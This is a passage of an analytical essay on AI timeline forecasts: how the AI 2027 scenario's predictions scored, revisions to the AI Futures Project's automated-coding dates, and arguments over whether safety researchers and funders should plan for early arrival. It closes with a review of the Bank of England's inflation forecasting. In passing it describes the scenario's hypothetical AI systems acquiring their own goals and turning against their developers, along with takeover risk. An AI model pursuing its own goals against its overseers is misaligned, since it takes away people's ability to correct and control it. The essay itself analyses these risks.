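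An online tracker whose creator has no connection with the authors sorts 53 of the scenario's predictions by status. In a 2026 count, 14 were confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 "emerging" and 9 not yet testable. The tracker's creator reports that 51% were confirmed, ahead or on track. The figure is 87% if the emerging and untestable predictions are excluded. The creator also noticed that risks were arriving before the general abilities that were supposed to cause them. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI in the story could do so. An average pace doesn't show this mismatch, which may matter more for safety work.

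A survey is a better comparison because it shows what other people expected at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of them fairly junior and inclined to expect powerful AI soon. The AI Futures Project helped with the analysis, so the survey isn't fully independent of the scenario.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
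| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

SWE-bench, the scenario's clearest miss, was the only benchmark that these forecasters overestimated. If the authors had made their mid-2025 prediction about hacking or computer use instead, and had been as wrong as the survey was, they would have scored above 100%. A single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of whether a scenario is running fast or slow.

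The survey also found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's AI progress about as well as people who expected it later. If a year of benchmark scores can't separate the two groups, then *AI 2027*'s accuracy on those scores is weak evidence about whether its later chapters will come true.

### The forecasts moved faster than the grades

During 2025 the AI Futures Project's forecasts had grown longer. In 2026 they shortened in every update. These are the median dates for fully automated coding:

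| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, the AI Futures Project gave two main reasons for expecting automated coding sooner. New measurements suggested that time horizons were doubling faster, about every four months in Kokotajlo's estimate rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Outsiders can check the first reason against data, but the second is a judgement about how capable AI must be to automate coding.

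By August the group favoured a new method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) start from how much faster AI makes programmers, and they assume that this speed-up minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that the speed-up was currently 2, that the doubling time was five months, and that coding would be automated at a speed-up of 20. Going from 1 (2 − 1) to 19 (20 − 1) takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median, from a fuller model, was six months earlier.

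The present speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4. The same formula gives May 2029 with a starting value of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4. The group was somewhat encouraged that this method, time horizons and company revenue all gave similar dates. But Kokotajlo and Lifland, using the same model with their own settings, were still 26 months apart. In an exchange published by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes part of the gap to intuition about where coding agents are heading.

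The August update also graded the scenario again and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Some of the improvement since February came from changing which predictions were graded. The graders dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and they split the estimate of AI's help with research into two. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed makes sense for tracking the present, but it means the difference between the February and August scores doesn't measure a change in speed.

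On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR now thought Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expected that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, the date Hobbhahn had already given, unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

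Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They tried to work out why and reached no firm conclusion. They deserve credit for reporting this openly, but it should make readers less confident in the new dates. The November update reaches 2027 by several methods, but a number of them use METR's estimate or Anthropic's figures about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range, much of the case for changing the dates would probably disappear.

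The reversal also shows why planners should be careful with such grades. In February, AI's contribution to research was one of the measures lowering the score. Nine months later, the same authors thought it was ahead of the scenario. A planner who took the 65% score as a reason to slow down would have done so just before the most important variable moved ahead of the scenario.

### What the grades leave untested

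The grades cover the part of the scenario that was easiest to forecast. The authors say they largely extended existing trends to write 2025 and 2026, and that their uncertainty rises sharply after that, once AI starts to accelerate its own development. Most of the lessons for alignment come from the events of 2027, which the authors thought could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

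The scenario's lessons depend on a causal chain in which AI speeds up research, the resulting systems acquire their own goals, competition discourages developers from stopping, and a short pause may or may not be enough to fix the systems. AI 2027 could score well on revenue and benchmarks even if only the first of these links held. METR's estimate is the first substantial evidence on whether AI speeds up research, and it favours the scenario. Nobody has yet been able to check whether more capable systems turn against their developers as the scenario describes, or whether a pause of a few months would be enough to fix them.

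The qualitative grading does bear on the link about competition. In the story, China's government starts merging the country's AI research into a single effort in mid-2026. The August review found no sign of this, which, taken alone, suggests weaker pressure to race. But the February grading found that the leading American companies were within about two months of one another, whereas in the story OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months. In the good ending, OpenBrain uses a few months of lead to make its systems safe. A company with a lead of two months or less can't do that alone, so agreements between companies matter more than the story implies. This is probably the most useful strategic finding in the exercise, but the 65% figure doesn't reflect it.

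The authors could learn more from their existing data by rerunning the forecast with the true inputs, as the Bank of England has done with its own forecasts. Computing power, an input to the scenario, was mostly on schedule in 2025, except possibly for the largest training runs. So where AI was less capable than predicted that year, the authors had probably overestimated how much the computing power would improve it.

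### From a scenario to a policy

AI Futures Project's next large project, *AI 2040*, recommends how the United States and China could delay superintelligence to 2040. Because this is a recommendation, it would be a mistake to grade it as a forecast when 2040 comes. But *AI 2040* also forecasts that superintelligence will arrive in 2030 unless the two governments act decisively.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the proposal on 9 July. By November the same group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Superintelligence in 2030 is still possible on that view, but governments would have to act much sooner. An early commenter thought the plan assumed that American leaders would accept the AI safety community's picture of the problem by 2028, and asked why it never considered the US government taking over the AI companies. Assuming political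 agreement by 2028 is already demanding in a plan that expects superintelligence in 2030. If AI can do all the top researchers' work in 2027, that agreement might come only after it was needed.

The group has adjusted its advice and now wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt at an international deal. Unlike most AI plans, this one includes a specific condition for changing course. If China refuses, the group would go on developing AI as slowly as possible without falling behind, while trying to slow China down.

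A few weeks later, the group applied its model to a policy decision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had delayed training its next model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran the six-week delay through the group's model and found that it would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

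The number may be small because the delay applies only to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, while Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. By his calculations, waiting before using a new model for AI research would have a larger effect. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If the 14-day wait stayed in place throughout, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the longer wait would delay it by about two months.

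Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that the same proposal would delay superintelligence by about four months with a 60-day wait and by 37 days with a 14-day wait. The delays are short, they explain, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their estimates are of the same order as Lifland's, but they used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so the agreement mainly shows that two groups can run that model and get similar results.

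The ranking of the two measures is probably more trustworthy than the estimate of two to three days. The waiting period would rank below the training delay only if the model were badly wrong about how much a single pretraining run contributes. The exact figure depends on the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research, and by November the model had proved badly wrong about that. Someone deciding whether a six-week delay is worthwhile would want to see the figure under several assumptions about the feedback, including some that the forecasters think unlikely, and to know what Anthropic does with the time. If its researchers use the six weeks to fix a serious flaw in how they monitor the next model, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

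## The argument over concentrating on early arrival dates

The AI Futures Project's November update made early arrival look more likely. Planners who accept its dates can still disagree about whether to concentrate on them, because the choice also depends on how much good their work would do if AI arrived on each date.

The strongest argument for concentrating on an early arrival date holds even if that date is unlikely. Suppose a safety team gives a 20% chance to powerful AI arriving within two years. If it does, few other people will have had time to prepare, and a year of the team's work does ten units of good. If AI arrives later, thousands of people will have joined the effort, and a year of work aimed at the later date does one unit. The expected value of preparing for the early date is 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the later one, so the team should prepare for the early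 date. Hobbhahn reasoned this way when he argued that even a modest chance of his 2027 scenario justified a plan for it.

In general form:

value of a plan = Σ P(s) × L(s)

The sum runs over the scenarios *s*, here the possible arrival dates, which must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. P(s) is the probability that *s* turns out to be the real one. L(s) is the plan's leverage in *s*, meaning how much good the effort does if *s* is real. (The safety team's sums treat each kind of preparation as worthless at the other date, which is rarely true.)

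How much leverage a plan has depends on the scenario. An AI safety course for school pupils has almost none if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but may have a great deal if it arrives in 2045. So "short timelines have more leverage" is really a claim about the best work somebody could do, and it can be true for some people and false for others. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney points out that people have paid far more attention to the probability of each timeline than to leverage.

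### Forethought's estimate for three dates

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill, is an attempt to estimate leverage. It covers three dates for the full automation of AI research and development:

- **End of 2027.** One of today's leading American companies gets there, progress afterwards is very fast, and no binding international agreement exists. The AI safety community has plenty of money and too little time to spend it.
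- **End of 2035.** The United States probably still leads, though China may have overtaken it, and different companies may be in front. Governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI.
- **End of 2045.** China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation is slower, so people may have a useful period in which to put human-level AI to work on safety.

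Taylor and MacAskill then separate two kinds of good. One is lowering the risk that AI systems take over. The other is improving the future if they don't, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. The newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the equation for any one date:

gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding takeover. K is the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale where takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. The subscript *b* marks the default outcome and *x* the outcome if the planner takes the best available action. The first half of the equation is the gain from preventing takeover, and it includes K_b. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth more for arrival dates where the default future without takeover would be better,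 a point that arguments about timelines usually leave out.

To estimate K, each author guessed four probabilities for each date and multiplied them. These are their figures for the two earlier dates:

| Probability, if AI does not take over | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
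| No other catastrophe does lasting damage | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| Those people reflect well and strike good bargains with others | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Value of the future (K) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor, but only the ratio between the future's values at different arrival dates matters here, and they roughly agree on that ratio. The future is worth about 30% more with the 2035 arrival date by Taylor's figures and about 50% more by MacAskill's.

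Suppose a researcher could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if automation came in 2035. On Taylor's figures, this is worth 0.01 × 0.27 = 0.0027. To do as much good if it came in 2027, the researcher would need a cut of 0.0027 ÷ 0.21, or about 1.3 points. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is about 1.5 points. A researcher who expects to exceed the threshold has more leverage in the 2027 case.

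The table also shows that most of the 30–50% comes from the last two probabilities. If those were the same at both dates, 2035 would be better by only about 4% on Taylor's figures and 6% on MacAskill's. Taylor describes her numbers for both probabilities as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure of the last. They say that repeating the exercise on a different day could easily have put the earlier date ahead, and that they care more about the idea of counting the value of the future than about their numbers.

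Forethought gives Taylor's K for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities for that date multiply to 0.16. If the probabilities are right, 2035 beats 2045 by about 75%, not the stated 93%, and the order of the dates doesn't change.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work against AI takeover immediately would meet the threshold, and so should concentrate on the early date. The risk of takeover is probably higher if advanced AI arrives early, so there is more risk to remove, and fewer other people will be working on it.

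They advise funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035. A short timeline leaves too few trained people and new projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars usefully. More time would also let resources grow. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of this money, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by two to six. Slower progress might even let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems to do research under human control, which would be much easier to scale up than hiring people.

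For work on improving the future in other ways, the pair tentatively favour concentrating on arrival in 2045. Such work matters only if people avoid takeover, which the pair think is more likely with more time to prepare. They are unsure whether the work itself would be easier, because planners would understand more by 2045 but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over AI developers than it has over today's leading companies.

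The note dates from January 2026, when the end of 2027 was almost two years away. It is now a little over a year away. The advice to researchers depended on whether they could start immediately, and fewer people can now start something new and finish it in time. But the closer deadline makes the advice to funders look stronger, at least for money not yet assigned to a project.

### Long projects under a broad forecast

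Ord's *Broad timelines* appeared two months later, in March, and warned against planning only for the date that looks most likely. He used Kokotajlo's probabilities of arrival in each US presidential term, in which the next term was the most likely but had only a 35% chance. A planner who prepared for that term alone would be unprotected if arrival came earlier and would miss the opportunities available if it came later.

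In *Broad timelines*, Ord accepts that governments and academics should do more to prepare for early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on it. His counterexample is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. It is still the right choice if it would do at least 1.25 times as much good as a quicker project. That threshold leaves out any extra value early work has because so few people are doing it. He adds that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best.

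The bar is higher under Kokotajlo's split, which puts a 37% chance on AI arriving after the next term. A project that does nothing until January 2033, and is worthless if AI arrives first, would keep only 37% of its value. It would have to be 2.7 times as good to match one that took effect immediately. Some books and research fields would still meet that bar.

The split is also out of date. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. That is higher than the split's 28% for a period ending a year later. On the new odds, even a project that pays off at the start of 2028 loses between a third and two-thirds of its value, and a five-year project loses more. Ord's argument for a broad distribution still holds, because the new range leaves a substantial chance of later dates. But his estimate that most of a book's value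 is safe depends on his much later median of 2038.

### Whether early work keeps its value

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on Ord's essay that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also argued that work aimed at early arrival has more leverage because few people are doing it, the risk is higher, and researchers can target their work more accurately when the world has changed less. He thinks people also reason better about problems that feel close.

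Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to carry over well if AI arrives late, and work aimed at long timelines to carry over less well if it arrives early. This claim matters more to anyone who doubts his dates, because if he is right, planning for an early date loses little even when the date is wrong. Another commenter was sceptical, arguing that Anthropic and others have used the prospect of early arrival to justify joining the AI race and then sped it up. That would do harm whenever AI arrives, and more if there would otherwise have been decades to prepare. But the objection applies to building frontier models, and hardly at all to work such as developing a better test for deception.

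Delaney adds an argument from option value, the value of being able to change course later. Someone who prepares for AI to arrive in 2028 has time to make a new plan if it doesn't, while someone who prepares for 2040 has no time to do so if it arrives in 2028. He makes an exception for work that has to happen in sequence and "cannot be speedrun at the end", such as building a community or negotiating some kinds of treaty.

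The argument for concentrating on early arrival dates has a large exception for work that takes years to produce results. A training programme that needs six years to produce capable researchers will have its first graduates in 2033 if it starts in 2027. If the funder waits until 2030 to see whether the early scenario fails, the first graduates will arrive in 2036.

| Powerful AI arrives | Years of graduates' work if the programme starts in 2027 | If it starts in 2030 |
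|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 0 | 0 |
| 2035 | 2 | 0 |
| 2045 | 12 | 9 |

Waiting loses none of the benefit if AI arrives in 2029 and a quarter of it if AI arrives in 2045. It loses all of the benefit if AI arrives at the middle date, which Taylor and MacAskill think funders should have in mind. So the option to switch later is valuable to a researcher who can change topic in a month, but much less valuable to whoever pays for the training.

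### Optimists and pessimists should choose different dates

Two of Delaney's other arguments seem to conflict. The first is that if the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it probably lies in scenarios where AI arrives unusually early, so planners should focus on those. The second is that if the overall risk is very high, the scenarios that avoid catastrophe are probably the ones with more time, so planners should focus on those instead.

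A standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, reconciles them. On this curve, extra effort achieves the most when the chances of success are even, and little when success is nearly certain or nearly impossible. If the risk of catastrophe is *r*, the effect of a little extra effort is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*).

An optimist might put the risk at 30% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. The early effect is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the late one is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05, so effort does over four times as much good in the early scenario. A pessimist who puts the risks at 97% and 70% gets 0.03 and 0.21, so effort does about seven times as much good in the late one. The two could agree on the probability of every arrival date and still, given their own risk estimates, be right to prepare for different ones. The model assumes that the same effort moves people equally far along the curve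 at both dates, which leaves out how crowded the field is, but it does show that early work doesn't necessarily have more leverage just because early arrival is more dangerous.

Delaney thinks the reasons for acting on early dates are a bit stronger overall, and tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which a forecaster thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. That date was in the first half of 2029 in Kokotajlo's spring forecast, and is before the end of 2027 in the November forecast. A date chosen this way will change whenever the forecast does. Delaney also grants that planners should in theory weigh every date.

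### How far the answer depends on the multipliers

tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, does weigh several periods, and puts explicit numbers on leverage. The starting point is the share of important decisions about AI that will fall in each period, which Greenblatt put at 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% afterwards. These shares run later than his arrival dates because people will still have a lot to decide after powerful AI exists. tlevin then multiplies the first share by 3, because early work is neglected and easier to aim, and the last by 1/3, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

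The multipliers come from an internal survey that the funder Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, which asked a slightly different question. tlevin says they may well be totally wrong. The last two columns below repeat the calculation with other multipliers for the first and last periods. One column uses a milder pair, and the other uses a pair for someone who thinks later work does more good, as Taylor and MacAskill think is true of work to improve the future.

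| Period | Greenblatt's shares | × 3 and × 1/3 (tlevin) | × 1.5 and × 2/3 | × 1/2 and × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 24% | 6% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 27% | 19% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% | 15% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 28% | 60% |

The weight on the period before 2029 ranges from 6% to 44% without any change in anyone's forecast. Doubling tlevin's multiplier to 6 and halving the other to 1/6 would raise the weight to 64%.

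tlevin applies the weights to a student who is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful until 2036, at the price of missing the period before 2029. On Greenblatt's shares alone, the student gains 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18 and loses 15, so the degree is worth taking. With tlevin's multiplier the loss rises to 45 and it clearly isn't. The break-even multiplier is 18/15, or 1.2. If early work is even a quarter more valuable than later work, the student should skip the degree, and nobody can measure leverage that finely.

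A change in the dates can also settle the question. If the first period's share rose from 15% to 30% and the others shrank in proportion, the student would lose 30 and gain about 15, even without a multiplier.

The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues in *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* that if small forecast updates determine whether a project is worth doing, it is probably too finicky to work on. That is sensible advice for anyone who can choose a project less sensitive to forecasts, but it doesn't help the student, who has to accept the place or turn it down.

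Greenblatt's reply and tlevin's calculation together should count as little more than one opinion, because tlevin takes the arrival dates, the shares and most of the case for early leverage from Greenblatt. The survey is the only separate source for the multipliers, and tlevin trusts it less than any other part of the calculation.

### When a plan for one scenario is right

Compare a plan built entirely around early arrival with one that hedges. Let *P* be the probability of early arrival, *G* the extra good the first plan does if AI does arrive early, and *C* the good it gives up if AI arrives late. The plan for one scenario is better when

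P × G > (1 − P) × C

At a 50% chance of early arrival, *G* only has to be larger than *C*, but at 15% it has to be almost six times as large. A plan for an unlikely scenario can therefore be right, but only if little is lost when the scenario doesn't happen. For that to be true, the work must still be useful if AI arrives later, or the planner must be able to catch up afterwards. Researchers can investigate both conditions without forecasting, for instance by checking whether monitoring tools built for last year's models still work on this year's.

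The inequality also has to hold for more than one forecaster's *P*. If *G* is three times *C*, the plan is right whenever *P* is above 25%. In the spring, it would have met that threshold on Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term, but not on Ord's 20% for the next five years. A planner in that position would need a reason for relying on one forecaster over the other.

How a whole field should divide its effort also depends on diminishing returns, because the hundredth team working on a problem usually adds less than the first. If every team added as much as the one before, the leverage formula would favour putting all the effort into the scenario it ranks highest. If each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, the field does best by dividing its effort in proportion to the weights. tlevin's figures lean heavily toward early arrival, but a proportional split would still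 put 56% of the effort into scenarios with arrival in 2029 or later.

A researcher at an AI company who builds monitoring tools can probably meet these conditions, since the tools are in use within months and the researcher can switch to something else in 2029. A foundation that funds much of the field probably can't, because if it drops the slow projects, nobody else is likely to start them in time.

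## The Bank of England's central forecast and the inflation it missed

A funder who commits to one arrival date needs a way to notice that the date was wrong and to work out whether the assumption or the reasoning was at fault. Central banks have far more practice at this. In October 2022, UK inflation reached 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's mid-2021 forecast. An outside reviewer, the Bank's own staff, one of its policymakers and three Oxford econometricians have since publicly examined the miss. They disagree about how much of it the Bank could have avoided.

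### How the Bank makes its forecast

The Bank's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee aims for consumer price inflation of 2%, mainly by setting the Bank's own interest rate, known as Bank Rate. Four times a year it publishes a forecast of inflation, economic growth and unemployment for the next three years. Bernanke, who sat in on the November 2023 round, describes a process that takes five or six weeks. Staff explain their current methods in the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

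Staff begin each round by updating the previous forecast. They take most of its conditioning paths, the paths they assume for inputs such as interest rates, from financial markets. Bank Rate follows the path that market prices imply, and oil and gas follow futures prices, which traders agree today for fuel delivered later. Staff assume the exchange rate will move half as far as differences in interest rates between countries would suggest. Taxes and public spending follow the government's latest announcement, even if nearly everyone expects a change. Under these rules, the committee does not have to predict the government's decisions or its own in public, but it sometimes publishes a forecast it does not expect to come true.

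Statistical models then supply the forecast for the first two quarters, or the first three for inflation. They extend recent patterns in the data and use almost no economic theory. For inflation, staff forecast the prices of individual goods and services and add them up. The longer forecast has to start from these results.

For the rest of the three years, staff use COMPASS, a model whose equations describe how households, companies and the central bank respond to one another. In the model, wages and prices adjust slowly, and everyone trusts the Bank to bring inflation back to 2% in the long run. Inflation therefore always returns to target, no matter what pushed it away. When Bernanke visited, COMPASS had no detailed financial or energy sector, so staff filled the gaps with more specialised models. They had stopped using COMPASS to work out the effects of interest rates, and relied on it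 mainly to combine other results and keep the totals consistent. Staff have since revised COMPASS.

Staff then adjust the models' results for anything the models leave out, and committee members add their own views over several weeks of meetings. For example, members came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages by more, and for longer, than the models predicted, so they raised the forecasts for both wages and inflation. Staff keep a record of these judgements from one forecast round to the next. The committee signs off the forecast in the week before it decides on Bank Rate. Until recently, the published forecast represented the committee's "best collective judgement". It is now a projection that staff propose and a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline.

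The Bank used to draw a fan chart around its central path, a set of coloured bands that widened further into the future. It expected the outcome to fall inside a narrow middle band about 30% of the time and inside the whole fan 90% of the time. Staff based the fan's width on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004. Committee members could widen the fan if they felt unusually uncertain, but they rarely did. More often they made it lopsided, to show that they thought inflation was more likely to be above the central path than below it.

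### The August 2021 forecast

In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and fall back to 2% by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. Between 2015 and 2019, the typical error in one-year-ahead forecasts had been about 0.6 points, so a fan chart drawn from past errors could give readers little idea that a miss this large was possible.

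At least two of the conditioning paths were badly wrong. The forecast assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77% below the actual price. Markets expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the committee raised it by 5.15. The second error partly offset the first, because inflation would probably have overshot by even more if the committee had kept to the interest rates in its forecast.

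Gas prices had risen by more than 600% in the year to January 2022, according to the Bank of England's figures. That was before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which is the event that accounts of the episode usually blame. Nobody preparing a forecast in August 2021 could be expected to foresee the increase, but forecasters working that winter could see much of it in the market.

### Other central banks did about as badly

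Bernanke compared the Bank with six other central banks, five of which had one-year-ahead inflation forecasts on a comparable timetable. The table gives each bank's root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. For example, errors of 1, 1 and 4 points average 2, but their root mean squared error is about 2.4.

| Central bank | Error, 2015–19 | Error, mid-2021 to autumn 2023 | Publishes alternative scenarios? |
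|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 3.07 | Rarely |
| Norges Bank (Norway) | 1.02 | 3.63 | A few |
| Reserve Bank of New Zealand | 0.65 | 4.22 | Not reported |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 4.60 | Occasionally |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 4.99 | Yes |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | 0.38 | 5.01 | A few |

The last column comes from Bernanke's description of practice around the time of his review. There is no sign in the table that publishing scenarios makes a central forecast more accurate. The Riksbank had the most accurate forecasts of the six before the pandemic and the least accurate afterwards, and the bank that did best in the surge rarely published scenarios. Six banks are too few to settle the question, and they did not face the same shock, since expensive gas hurt Britain and the euro area more than most. Scenarios are supposed to prepare policymakers for a central forecast that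 turns out wrong, and these error figures cannot measure how well they do that.

Private forecasters did no better. The average British forecast had a root mean squared error of 4.67 points over the same period, almost the same as the Bank's. The two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.97, so any fault in the Bank's methods was common to the profession. Bernanke concluded that there was little reason to single the Bank out for criticism.

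### What Bernanke recommended

Bernanke was less concerned with the size of the errors than with whether the Bank would notice when the economy had changed. Such changes are harder to notice when each forecast builds on the last one, or when judgement hides a faulty model. Suppose a model predicts too little wage growth every quarter, and committee members add half a point each time because they have learned to distrust it. The published forecast looks sensible, so nobody has to find out which equation is wrong.

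Bernanke's fifth recommendation was that staff should report large errors and their causes, especially errors that the conditioning paths cannot explain. They should also meet the committee regularly to discuss whether a key assumption or model needs replacing. Some of the people he interviewed remembered similar "forecast challenge" meetings in the past. Bernanke also gave a rough test for groupthink. It may be the problem if the same faults in models or judgements persist, but probably is not if most errors come from inputs that nobody could have predicted.

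Recommendation 7 was to set alternative scenarios beside the central forecast as a matter of routine. Bernanke saw four uses for them:

- comparing what would happen under different paths for interest rates
- estimating how much damage a particular risk would do, such as another jump in energy prices
- finding out what a policy would do if the committee is wrong about how the economy works
- dividing a past error among assumptions, judgements and other causes

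The Bank had already seen how useful the second kind could be. From August 2019, its forecasts assumed that energy prices would follow futures prices for six months and then stay flat. In August 2022, with gas at record levels, this rule held an extreme price for the rest of the forecast, even though futures prices implied that gas would get cheaper. The committee also looked at a scenario in which energy prices followed futures prices throughout the forecast. With that scenario already prepared, it took the committee one quarter to adopt the same path for the central forecast, in November. Gas prices then fell even faster than futures prices had implied.

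Recommendation 8 was to publish the scenarios that best explain a decision, without committing to repeat them each time. Recommendation 9 was to give the central forecast less prominence and to warn people clearly when the committee does not believe the forecast's assumptions. In February 2021, for example, the Bank forecast high unemployment because it had to assume that the government's scheme to pay furloughed workers' wages would end on schedule. Almost everyone expected an extension, and the government soon announced one. In November 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession, largely because markets implied higher interest rates than the committee probably expected to set. The Governor explained this at the press conference, but anyone who read only the headline would have missed it.

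Bernanke also advised the Bank to drop the fan charts. He found that the committee's adjustments to their width and shape had little or no basis in data. Staff built separate charts for inflation, growth and unemployment, although the three move together. Most of the journalists and financial-market participants he interviewed thought the charts were little use for communication. He proposed replacing them with a record of past forecast errors and a discussion of the main risks.

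Coroneo objects that scenarios and probability ranges do different jobs. A scenario traces the effects of one risk that someone chose to describe, while a range also allows for other risks. The committee's April 2026 report offered scenarios and no central forecast. In *Central reservations*, a speech he gave after that report, committee member Alan Taylor (2026) agrees that ranges matter: "even if one takes out the fan chart, the fan is still there." Bernanke argues persuasively that the Bank drew its fan charts badly, but probabilities are still necessary, because readers given three scenarios without odds have to guess the odds themselves.

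### Scoring ten years of forecasts

The Bank answered the fifth recommendation with its evaluation report of January 2026. Staff scored forecasts made between 2015 and 2025 for inflation, economic growth, wage growth and unemployment, and compared them with rival forecasts.

A fair comparison needs real-time data, meaning the figures forecasters had when they made each forecast. Statisticians revise growth and wage figures for years, so a rival model with access to the corrected figures would have an unfair advantage. Staff therefore rebuilt each rival forecast from the data available at the time. To measure outcomes, they used estimates from three years later where these existed. The choice of outcome data can greatly change the measured error. For forecasts since August 2021, the typical error in growth over the four quarters to publication was 0.5 points against the first official figures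 and 1.4 points against the later ones.

The staff ran three kinds of test, including tests of accuracy and bias. The accuracy tests showed that the typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead grew from 0.6 percentage points before the pandemic to 3.7 in 2022–25. The bias tests checked whether the errors averaged out to zero. For inflation, they did before the pandemic, or very nearly. Afterwards the forecasts were much too low on average, but so were those of a simple statistical model, which suggests that most of the shocks happened to push inflation up.

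A forecast is efficient if its makers could not have improved it with information they already had. One test of efficiency checks whether past revisions predict later ones. If staff who raise a forecast this quarter are likely to raise it again next quarter, they should have raised it further the first time. The forecasts for growth and unemployment failed this test, while those for wages passed and those for inflation passed narrowly. The gradual adjustment that worried Bernanke would produce predictable revisions, so these results give his diagnosis some statistical support, though not for inflation, which prompted his review.

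The Bank's inflation forecasts compared well with the rival forecasts in the short term, but were at best as accurate at longer horizons. In the table, a number above 1 means the rival made larger errors than the Bank.

| Rival forecast of inflation | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses only past inflation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Statistical model with 20 variables | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
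| COMPASS without any judgement | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

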